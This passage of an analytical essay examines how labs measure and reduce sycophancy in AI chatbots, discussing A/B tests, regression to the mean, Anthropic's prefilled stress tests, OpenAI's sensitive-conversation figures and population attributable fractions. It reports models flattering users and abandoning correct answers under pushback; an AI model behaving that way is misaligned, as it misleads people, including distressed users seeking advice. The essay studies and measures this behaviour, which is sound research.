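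OpenAI also ran both models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a bad response. The average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. That is close to the reductions in real traffic, though a score and a rate are different measures. Both models received the same triggers, so this result makes it more likely that the reduction in real traffic came mostly from how the new model responds rather than from a change in what users did.

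The gap between the 69% reduction among free users and the 75% reduction among paid users is harder to interpret. OpenAI can randomly assign a model to each user, but users choose whether to pay. Paid users may ask about different subjects or have longer conversations, so their larger reduction does not mean that paying makes GPT-5 less sycophantic.

#### What random assignment leaves unequal

Random assignment equalizes what users bring to their first conversation, but the models can influence everything after that. If one model draws more pushback because it is franker, a comparison of overall rates should include the effect of that extra pushback. But comparing only the conversations with pushback would reintroduce the selection effect seen with the frank and flattering models.

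Conversation length can cause a similar problem. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 10% of their responses about relationships and 1% of their responses about software. Each has 100 users with a relationship question and 900 with a software question. Conversations contain 10 responses, except that the second model's warmth extends its relationship conversations to 20. In a random sample of responses, the first model will be sycophantic 1.9% of the time and the second 2.6%, even though they are equally sycophantic on each topic. The second model does produce more sycophancy, but because its relationship conversations are longer, not because it is more susceptible.

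Triggers in a user's opening message are safer to compare. If someone gives a one-sided account of an argument before the model has replied, the model cannot have provoked that account. A company could therefore compare models' susceptibility to one-sided framing using the first message each person sends after being assigned a model. Later conversations are less suitable because people who enjoyed being flattered may come back more often.

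An A/B test also measures only what the company chooses to measure. In spring 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company soon withdrew it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that its A/B tests had suggested users liked the model. The tests may have been accurate about that, but they did not measure sycophancy.

### Reporting distress and response quality separately

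Without a randomized test, a company can make changes over time easier to interpret by publishing separate figures for how often the trigger occurs and how the model responds to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) does something close to this.

| | Users affected in a given week | Messages | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
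| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The first two columns show estimates of how often the trigger occurs. The last shows an estimate of how much less often ChatGPT gave an undesired response in such conversations with the October 2025 update to GPT-5 than with the August version. OpenAI warns that its frequency estimates may change considerably as its methods improve and its users change.

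Keeping the figures separate is useful because they can move in different directions. If the rate of undesired responses to distressed messages fell by 65% while distressed messages became twice as common, the share of all messages that get an undesired response would fall by only 30%. That overall rate alone would make the improvement look less than half as large as it was. But OpenAI did not publish the rates of undesired responses, so readers cannot calculate how many people still receive them.

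The rate of bad responses to distressed users can also change when the group counted as distressed changes. Suppose that a classifier finds 1,000 messages from people in severe distress and that the model responds badly to 40% of them. The company then improves the classifier so that it also finds 1,000 messages from people in milder distress, where the model responds badly only 5% of the time. The overall rate falls to 22.5%, an apparent improvement of 44%, but the model hasn't changed. Reporting the rates for severe and mild distress separately would reveal this.

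ChatGPT's responses can also change without a change in any model. OpenAI had also started sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65% reduction for self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so the figure does not measure the improvement in the model alone.

### Anthropic's stress test

Anthropic used the training scenarios from its advice study to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, then tested both on real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button.

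In a technique called prefilling, each model received part of a conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and wrote the next response. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so flattery in the earlier replies makes a frank answer harder. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Both new models also did better in advice conversations overall.

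As in scripted replay tests, every model faces the same user messages, so differences in trigger frequency cannot explain the result. But the test measures whether a model can recover after a conversation has started badly, not whether it would have responded badly itself. Anthropic made this point about an earlier stress test, in which models continued conversations about suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%.

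A model that avoids sycophancy from the start of a conversation may still fail to correct course in one that is already sycophantic. When Anthropic ran an earlier version of the sycophancy stress test, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Yet in simulated conversations that each model handled from the start, both were far less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. Anthropic thinks Haiku recovered more often because its training had emphasized disagreement, sometimes to a degree users might find excessive.

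The stress test also can't establish that the new training scenarios caused the improvement, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many things change from one model to the next, and Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without those scenarios. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship scenarios and one without, would show whether the scenarios caused the improvement.

### Regression to the mean

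Choosing conversations because a model failed in them creates another problem, regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result and measure them again, the second result is usually less extreme, because some of the cases were extreme only by chance.

Suppose an old model handles 1,000 conversations. It is sycophantic 80% of the time in the 100 that are difficult for it, and 10% of the time in the other 900. On average, it will be sycophantic in 170 conversations, 80 of them difficult and 90 easy. If testers collect those 170 and run the same model on them again, it will be sycophantic in about 64 of the difficult ones and 9 of the easy ones. That is 73 out of 170, so the rate drops from 100% to 43% with no change to the model.

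Real models do fail this inconsistently. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a test of Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts. At least one failure occurred on 771 prompts with five responses per prompt and on 1,554 with 150, although the failure rate across all responses was nearly the same. Whether a prompt gets listed as a failure therefore depends partly on chance.

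*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured the resulting error by reanalyzing a benchmark that compares how well AI agents complete tasks with and without added "skills". In cases chosen because the agent had done very well without the skills, adding them seemed to reduce success by 16.1 percentage points. In separate trials of the same cases, which were not used to select them, the reduction was only 0.5 points. In cases chosen because the skills seemed harmful, the average reduction was 56.2 points in the trials used for selection and 9.9 in the separate trials, so some of the harm was real but selection had made it look more than five times as large.

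The remedy is to rerun the old model and compare the new model's responses with the old model's new responses instead of its original failures. Anthropic appears to have done this. Its chart compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, and according to the caption, Anthropic prefilled models with the selected conversations and graded the new responses. Anthropic doesn't explicitly confirm that it reran Opus 4.6, but it reported a fresh result for an older model, Opus 4.1, in the self-harm test.

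#### Why running the old model again is not enough

Rerunning the old model removes the effect of luck, but the selected conversations still overrepresent that model's particular weaknesses. Suppose a new model also has 100 difficult conversations among the 1,000 and behaves just like the old one in difficult and easy conversations, but only 50 of its difficult conversations are also difficult for the old model.

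| Invented example | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in all 1,000 conversations | 17% | 17% |
| Sycophancy in the 170 selected, when run again | 43% | 29% |

The new model is no better overall, even though it looks a third less sycophantic on the test. The test leaves out most of the conversations where the new model does worst, because nobody selected conversations where it had failed.

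Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a pattern like this in two versions of Meta's Llama model. Cacioli asked each version 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, and then set aside those that both versions always got right or both always got wrong. Among the remaining questions that the older version had usually answered wrongly, the newer one did reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Among those the older version had usually answered correctly, the newer one did reliably worse on 105 and better on none. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. A test built from the older version's failures would have made the update look like a triumph, and a test built from its successes would have made it look like a disaster. (Some of this is unavoidable, since a score near zero has little room to fall.)

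The effect on Anthropic's result depends on how similar the models' weaknesses are and which models produced the original conversations. Anthropic's two examples of older responses come from Sonnet 4.6. In the invented example, selection alone would halve the rate only if the new model shared about a quarter of the old one's difficult conversations. Successive Claude models probably share more than that, so most of the improvement is likely to be real. But the improvement may be smaller in ordinary relationship conversations, especially because Anthropic based its training scenarios on the same kinds of failure it used to choose the test.

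OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly reports scores for the October update on two new sets of difficult conversations, built around cases where OpenAI's existing models had not responded ideally. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% for the August model to 92.6% for the update on mental health, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. On the other eleven sets, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 12.5. OpenAI ran the August model again on the new sets, so luck in the original responses does not explain the large gains there, and the update was specifically meant to improve these two areas. Still, the new sets favor any model whose weaknesses differ from those of its predecessors, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

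The same mistake can affect experiments that change one feature of a conversation. *Propensity Inference* (2026) warns against adjusting a test until a model misbehaves, then removing one feature and treating any improvement as that feature's effect. Some improvement is likely whatever the tester removes. For example, if testers keep rewriting an argument until a model gives in, deleting the user's insults may appear to help even if the insults made no difference.

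Testers can avoid most of this by choosing conversations for what the user did, regardless of how the model responded. They might take a random sample of relationship conversations with pushback, cut each one off just after the user's objection, and have both models write the next reply. Anthropic's earlier sycophancy stress test came close to this, because it used a broad set of older conversations that weren't filtered for bad responses. If failures are too rare for random sampling, testers can collect failures from both models and report each set separately. Each set will favor the model it didn't come from, so an improvement that appears in both is unlikely to come from selection.

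## Where should a lab aim a fix?

A lab can reduce sycophancy by making a trigger rarer (lowering p), by training the model to respond better when the trigger occurs (lowering s1), or by reducing the sycophancy that occurs without it (lowering s0). These fixes differ greatly in how much they can achieve. On Anthropic's published figures, reducing Claude's rate of sycophancy in relationship advice to its rate in other advice would prevent about a quarter of all sycophantic advice conversations. Reducing how often users push back about relationships to the rate for other topics would prevent less than 1%.

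### Matching the fix to the cause

If a trigger is common in many domains, the lab should train the model to resist it in all of them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested one way to do this on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. The model answers a plain multiple-choice question. The researchers then add a sentence in which the user favors a wrong option, and train the model to respond as it did before. A second version trains the model's internal activity on the altered question to match its activity on the plain one. Both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts on a separate set of questions, without making the models less accurate when the user gave no opinion.

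Because the model supplies its own target answers, this training can bring s1 down to s0 but can't lower s0. If Claude already flatters people who describe a quarrel without arguing with it, consistency training would teach it to flatter people who do argue with it just as much. The method also works only if the added words shouldn't change the answer. A user's preference for option B doesn't affect the answer to an arithmetic problem. But someone who disputes advice to be patient with a partner may add that the partner has hit them, and then the advice should change. The lab would have to keep such cases out of the training pairs, or train on them separately with a different target answer.

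Resistance also has to carry over to wordings the lab did not train on. Shapira and colleagues removed a small part of a model's network that contributed to sycophancy. The model's sycophancy score fell from 51.3 to 29.4 with the wording they had used to choose what to remove, and from 53.5 to 31.6 with more natural wording. The training method matters too. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), reinforcement learning did 9% better than supervised training when the researchers reworded the user's challenge. Carrying over to a different kind of influence is harder. Shapira and colleagues also built a sycophancy detector that worked almost perfectly on paraphrases but, at its original threshold, did no better than chance when the influence took another form. A lab that has dealt with pushback should therefore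 test one-sided framing separately.

For one-sided framing, the lab can also change what the model asks. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times story about an internal OpenAI review. The reviewers warned that ChatGPT could start analyzing a relationship before it had enough context and give definite answers to questions like "Will he love me again?" A model that first asked how the partner would describe the argument would less often have to judge one account alone. The user would still be the only source, so the answer couldn't settle who was right, but it might give the model reason for doubt. Extra questions also lengthen the conversation, which gives the model more chances to be sycophantic.

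A lab can measure whether this works. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about personal conflicts. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's perspective. An automatic classifier labeled these prompts and agreed with human annotators 85% and 94% of the time, so a lab could probably use the same label on its own logs.

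A model that is highly susceptible in one domain needs training in that domain. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, found that susceptibility can also vary by language. They asked three models the same questions in six languages and raised the same four kinds of objection in each. On one set of questions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese, so training it equally in every language would waste much of the effort. For GPT-5.4 mini, the range was only 16% to 26%, and no language stood out.

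Pokharel and Agrawal also separated cases where a model abandoned a correct answer from cases where its first answer was already wrong. On the same questions, 64% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B changed had been wrong to begin with, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4 mini. They argue that a model that abandons correct answers needs more resistance to pressure, while one that starts with wrong answers needs more knowledge. The argument is sensible, but their own experiments with prompts support it only in part. For both kinds of failure, and in all three models, instructions to reason before answering worked better than instructions to hold firm.

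If the baseline rate is high, the lab should look for other triggers. Claude is probably sycophantic in about a fifth of relationship conversations where the user doesn't push back, and training it to resist pushback would not fix those. The lab could label the conversations without pushback for length, one-sided framing and requests for validation, then compare sycophancy rates across those labels. If none of these features makes much difference, the lab's remaining option is to train on the whole domain.

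### The population attributable fraction

Epidemiologists estimate how much a fix could achieve with the population attributable fraction (PAF), the share of all cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* traces the idea to a 1953 paper by Levin on lung cancer. If O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected without the exposure, then

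PAF = (O − E) ÷ O.

*Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) gives an early example from Richard Doll. He estimated that England and Wales would have had 1,875 lung cancer deaths instead of 11,189 if nobody had smoked, so smoking's PAF was 83%.

For a trigger in a chat log, the expected rate without the trigger is s0, so the PAF is the crude rate minus s0, divided by the crude rate. Writing RR for the ratio s1 ÷ s0 and substituting the crude-rate formula gives Levin's version:

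PAF = p × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)].

The PAF therefore rises with both the frequency of the trigger and the strength of its effect. Vivarium Research's *Population Attributable Fractions* points out that it will differ between populations for this reason. In the invented domains, pushback has a PAF of 64% in A and 22% in B, although the model gives way to it more readily in B. A high PAF identifies a trigger worth dealing with, but it doesn't measure how susceptible the model is to that trigger.

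### Comparing fixes on Anthropic's figures

About 90 of every 1,000 advice conversations are sycophantic, and 30 of those are about relationships. The reductions in the table come from applying the PAF arithmetic to Anthropic's rounded percentages. Anthropic did not publish the reductions themselves.

| Change | Sycophantic conversations avoided per 1,000 | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Users push back about relationships only as often as elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.7% |
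| Pushback stops adding sycophancy in relationship conversations | 5 | 6% |
| Pushback stops adding sycophancy in every domain | 12 | 14% |
| Spirituality's rate falls to the average of the seven smaller-rate domains | 13 | 15% |
| The relationship rate halves | 15 | 17% |
| The relationship rate falls to the average elsewhere | 22 | 24% |

The top row is so small because pushback would disappear from only about seven of the 120 relationship conversations.

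For pushback in every domain, p is 15.7% and RR is 2, so the PAF is 0.157 ÷ 1.157, or 13.6%. (Dividing the 1.4 points of extra sycophancy by Anthropic's overall rate of 9% would give 16%, because the published rates are slightly inconsistent.) The row for pushback only in relationship conversations assumes that pushback doubles the sycophancy rate there too.

In the bottom row, the exposure is the topic. If relationship conversations had the 6.8% rate of the other domains, there would be 68 sycophantic conversations instead of 90. Because the published percentages are rounded, this reduction could be anywhere from 21% to 29%, which is still larger than the 11% to 16% reduction for pushback in every domain. The spirituality row is less certain because it assumes that spirituality makes up 4% of advice conversations.

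All of these savings, except the one from halving the relationship rate, assume that the fix works completely. For changes that remove only part of an exposure, Mansournia and Altman recommend a related measure, the generalised impact fraction. A fix that removed half of the extra sycophancy under pushback would save about 7%. Halving the relationship rate would save more than eliminating the effect of pushback everywhere.

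### What the savings assume

The PAF is correct only if the trigger causes the extra cases. If upset users both argue more and get softer answers whether or not they argue, teaching Claude to handle arguments will prevent less than 14% of cases. The figure for relationship questions is correct only if Claude can learn to answer them as well as it answers other questions. Some of the gap may remain because relationship questions are harder, and some may come from classifier errors, which training Claude wouldn't fix.

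The calculation can also underestimate how much a fix would help. For the invented frank model, pushback caused 60 of the 260 sycophantic conversations, so its true PAF is 23%. The formula gives −1% because users pushed back only after frank answers. The 14% figure for Claude could be too low for the same reason.

Mansournia and Altman mention another assumption, that removing the exposure does not change other risk factors. They give the example of people who stop smoking and then drink less. Similarly, if a model holds its position, the user might object a second and third time, or leave, and either would change the rate.

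The two fixes also overlap, because a sycophantic relationship conversation with pushback counts toward both. If pushback doubles the rate on every topic, making both fixes would prevent about 34% of cases, less than the 38% sum of their separate effects (24% for relationships and 14% for pushback). The pushback fix would prevent only another 10% if made second, and the relationship fix another 20%. Columbia Public Health describes a method by Eide and Gefeller that averages over all possible orders, which here would attribute about 22% to relationships and 12% to pushback. Without such a correction, the separate fractions for pushback, one-sided framing and conversation length could add up to more than 100%.

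### Anthropic's choice of target

Anthropic aimed its fix at relationships rather than spirituality because of the volume of relationship conversations. Under the 4% assumption, spirituality accounts for about 15 sycophantic conversations per 1,000, half as many as relationships.

Anthropic based its synthetic relationship scenarios on the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. For each scenario, Claude wrote two responses, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The training therefore combined two of the possible targets, a trigger (pushback) and a domain (relationships).

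*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) already used invented examples to train models not to follow a user's opinion, but warned that its data might not fix every case of sycophancy. It also did not test whether the models would still agree with users who made correct statements about addition. The equivalent check for Anthropic would use relationship scenarios in which the user is right to object.

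In the stress test, sycophancy halved in relationship advice with Opus 4.7 and also fell across all the advice domains, but Anthropic can't attribute this to the scenarios. Suppose the scenarios did cause the improvement, and the underlying problem was a general weakness to pushback. Then what Claude learned from arguments about partners could also help it in arguments about pensions. Training on relationships would prevent about 14% of cases instead of 6%, and the choice of domain would hardly matter. A lab could write its scenarios about whichever topic its graders judge most reliably.

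But reducing a weakness to pushback can't easily account for the size of the improvement. If pushback doubles the rate of sycophancy, removing its effect would halve the rate only in a test where every conversation contained pushback. In ordinary relationship conversations, it would lower the rate from 25% to about 21%. Pushback may have been more common than usual in the stress test, which used selected conversations, but it probably wasn't in every one. It seems more likely that the new models also became less sycophantic when nobody argued, either because of these scenarios, which also included one-sided detail, or because of something else in their training.

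Anthropic's two examples fit this explanation. In one, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth after pushback, whereas Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In the other, a user who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, and Mythos Preview declined to guess. This second example isn't about relationships, and Anthropic doesn't mention any pushback in it.

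There is also some evidence that the weakness to pushback remained. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news story about the model's system card, reports that Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". The testers were trying to make the model fail, so their judgment is weak evidence of how often this happens.

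Anthropic could test these explanations by running the old and new models on a random sample of advice conversations and publishing s1 and s0 for each domain. If the problem was a general weakness to pushback, s1 should have fallen in every domain while s0 stayed about the same. If Claude was too eager to please in general, both should have fallen.

### Crude rates or conditional rates?

Anthropic chose its targets by volume, which means following the crude rates. There is a good case for this, because crude rates reflect what users encounter. A lab that chose its targets by conditional rates alone might spend months on a trigger that hardly anyone uses.

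Crude counts are a flawed guide because they depend on who is using the model. According to Faisal, nearly half of the life-advice conversations on ChatGPT concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, while Anthropic files 12% of Claude's advice conversations under relationships. The categories differ, but suppose relationships grew to half of Claude's advice conversations and its sycophancy rates stayed at 25% there and 6.8% elsewhere. Bringing the relationship rate down to 6.8% would then prevent 57% of sycophantic conversations instead of 24%, although Claude itself had not changed. A company that built an astrology app on Claude would care more about the 38% rate in spirituality than about how rarely people raise the subject on claude.ai.

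Conditional rates are more stable when the users change, provided new users resemble the old ones within each domain and trigger. They also help a lab decide which kind of training to try, so a lab should use them to design a fix and to check that it lasts. It should choose its next target mainly by the number of cases a fix could prevent, but also consider how much work the fix would take. Anthropic attributes some of the sycophancy in spirituality to Claude playing a fortune teller, which sounds like a narrower problem than taking sides in a quarrel. If it takes much less work to fix, a fix that prevents 13 sycophantic conversations per 1,000 may be the better place to start.

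### Severity

In all of these counts, a flattering horoscope and a mistaken verdict on a marriage count equally. Anthropic found people asking Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, and some said they used AI because they could not afford or reach a professional. A sycophantic answer to one of these questions could do far more harm than most other sycophantic answers.

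Anthropic's post does not state the sycophancy rate for health. If it is about 5%, close to the average outside relationships and spirituality, health accounts for about 14 sycophantic conversations per 1,000, compared with 30 for relationships. Health would then deserve priority if its sycophantic answers were, on average, a little more than twice as harmful as those about relationships.

Nobody has measured that ratio. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of disempowerment potential are a partial substitute. A lab could use a similar scale to report severe cases separately instead of inventing a weight for each domain, but severe cases are rare, so their rates will be much less precise.

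### High-risk cases, whole populations and vulnerable groups

Public health officials face the same choice about where to focus. Diderichsen and colleagues describe three strategies: identifying and treating individuals at high risk, reducing exposure across the whole population, and concentrating on groups that are more exposed, more susceptible or less able to cope.

For a chatbot, the high-risk strategy is to identify individual conversations that are likely to go wrong and handle them differently, as OpenAI does when it sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. Its success depends on how well a classifier can identify these conversations while they are still going on. The whole-population strategy is to train the model to behave better with everyone, and the vulnerable-group strategy is to focus on particular domains or on users in distress.

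Diderichsen and colleagues point out that an equal reduction in exposure helps susceptible groups most. Similarly, if pushback doubled sycophancy on every topic and a lab trained that effect away everywhere, the rate would fall by about 4 percentage points in relationship conversations and 1 point elsewhere. About 60% of the prevented cases would still be in the other domains, because those have seven times as many conversations.

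How a program reaches people also matters. Information campaigns about smoking and diet have worked less well among disadvantaged groups, whereas tobacco taxes can have a larger effect on people with low incomes. A setting that lets users ask for blunter advice resembles an information campaign, because the people who most need it may be the least likely to turn it on. A change to the model's default behavior reaches them without their having to do anything.

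Universal measures may still leave vulnerable people at greater risk. Diderichsen and colleagues cite evidence that lead exposure harms the development of poor children more than that of other children, and suggest that such differences can justify stricter limits for everyone. A lab could likewise set its acceptable sycophancy rate by what is safe for users in distress rather than what is tolerable on average. For Claude's advice, the figures support general training against sycophancy, with extra work on relationship advice and a separate check on high-stakes questions.

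### The minimum table to publish

Outsiders could check such a decision if labs published one table for each trigger. The table below shows the format, using the invented domains A and B and invented classifier error rates.

| Domain | Pushback | Conversations | Labeled sycophantic | Rate (95% interval) | Sycophancy classifier: sensitivity, specificity | Pushback classifier: sensitivity, specificity |
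|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 600 | 120 | 20% (17–23%) | 90%, 99% | 85%, 97% |
| A | No | 400 | 20 | 5% (3–8%) | 90%, 99% | 85%, 97% |
| B | Yes | 100 | 30 | 30% (22–40%) | 90%, 97% | 80%, 98% |
| B | No | 900 | 72 | 8% (6–10%) | 90%, 97% | 80%, 98% |

The counts are enough to calculate trigger frequencies, standardized rates, the decomposition of a gap and the PAF, but the error rates can change the conclusions. In conversations without pushback, B's sycophancy rate is 3 points higher than A's. Correcting for labeling errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 5.7% for B and 4.5% for A, a gap of 1.3 points before rounding. Ideally, the lab would also report separate error rates for conversations with and without the trigger, and the number of human-labeled conversations used to estimate them.

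The table also needs the model version, the dates, the classifier's instructions and the rules for including conversations. A row with very few conversations could endanger someone's privacy, so the lab may have to merge small domains. If it does, it should name the ones it merged.
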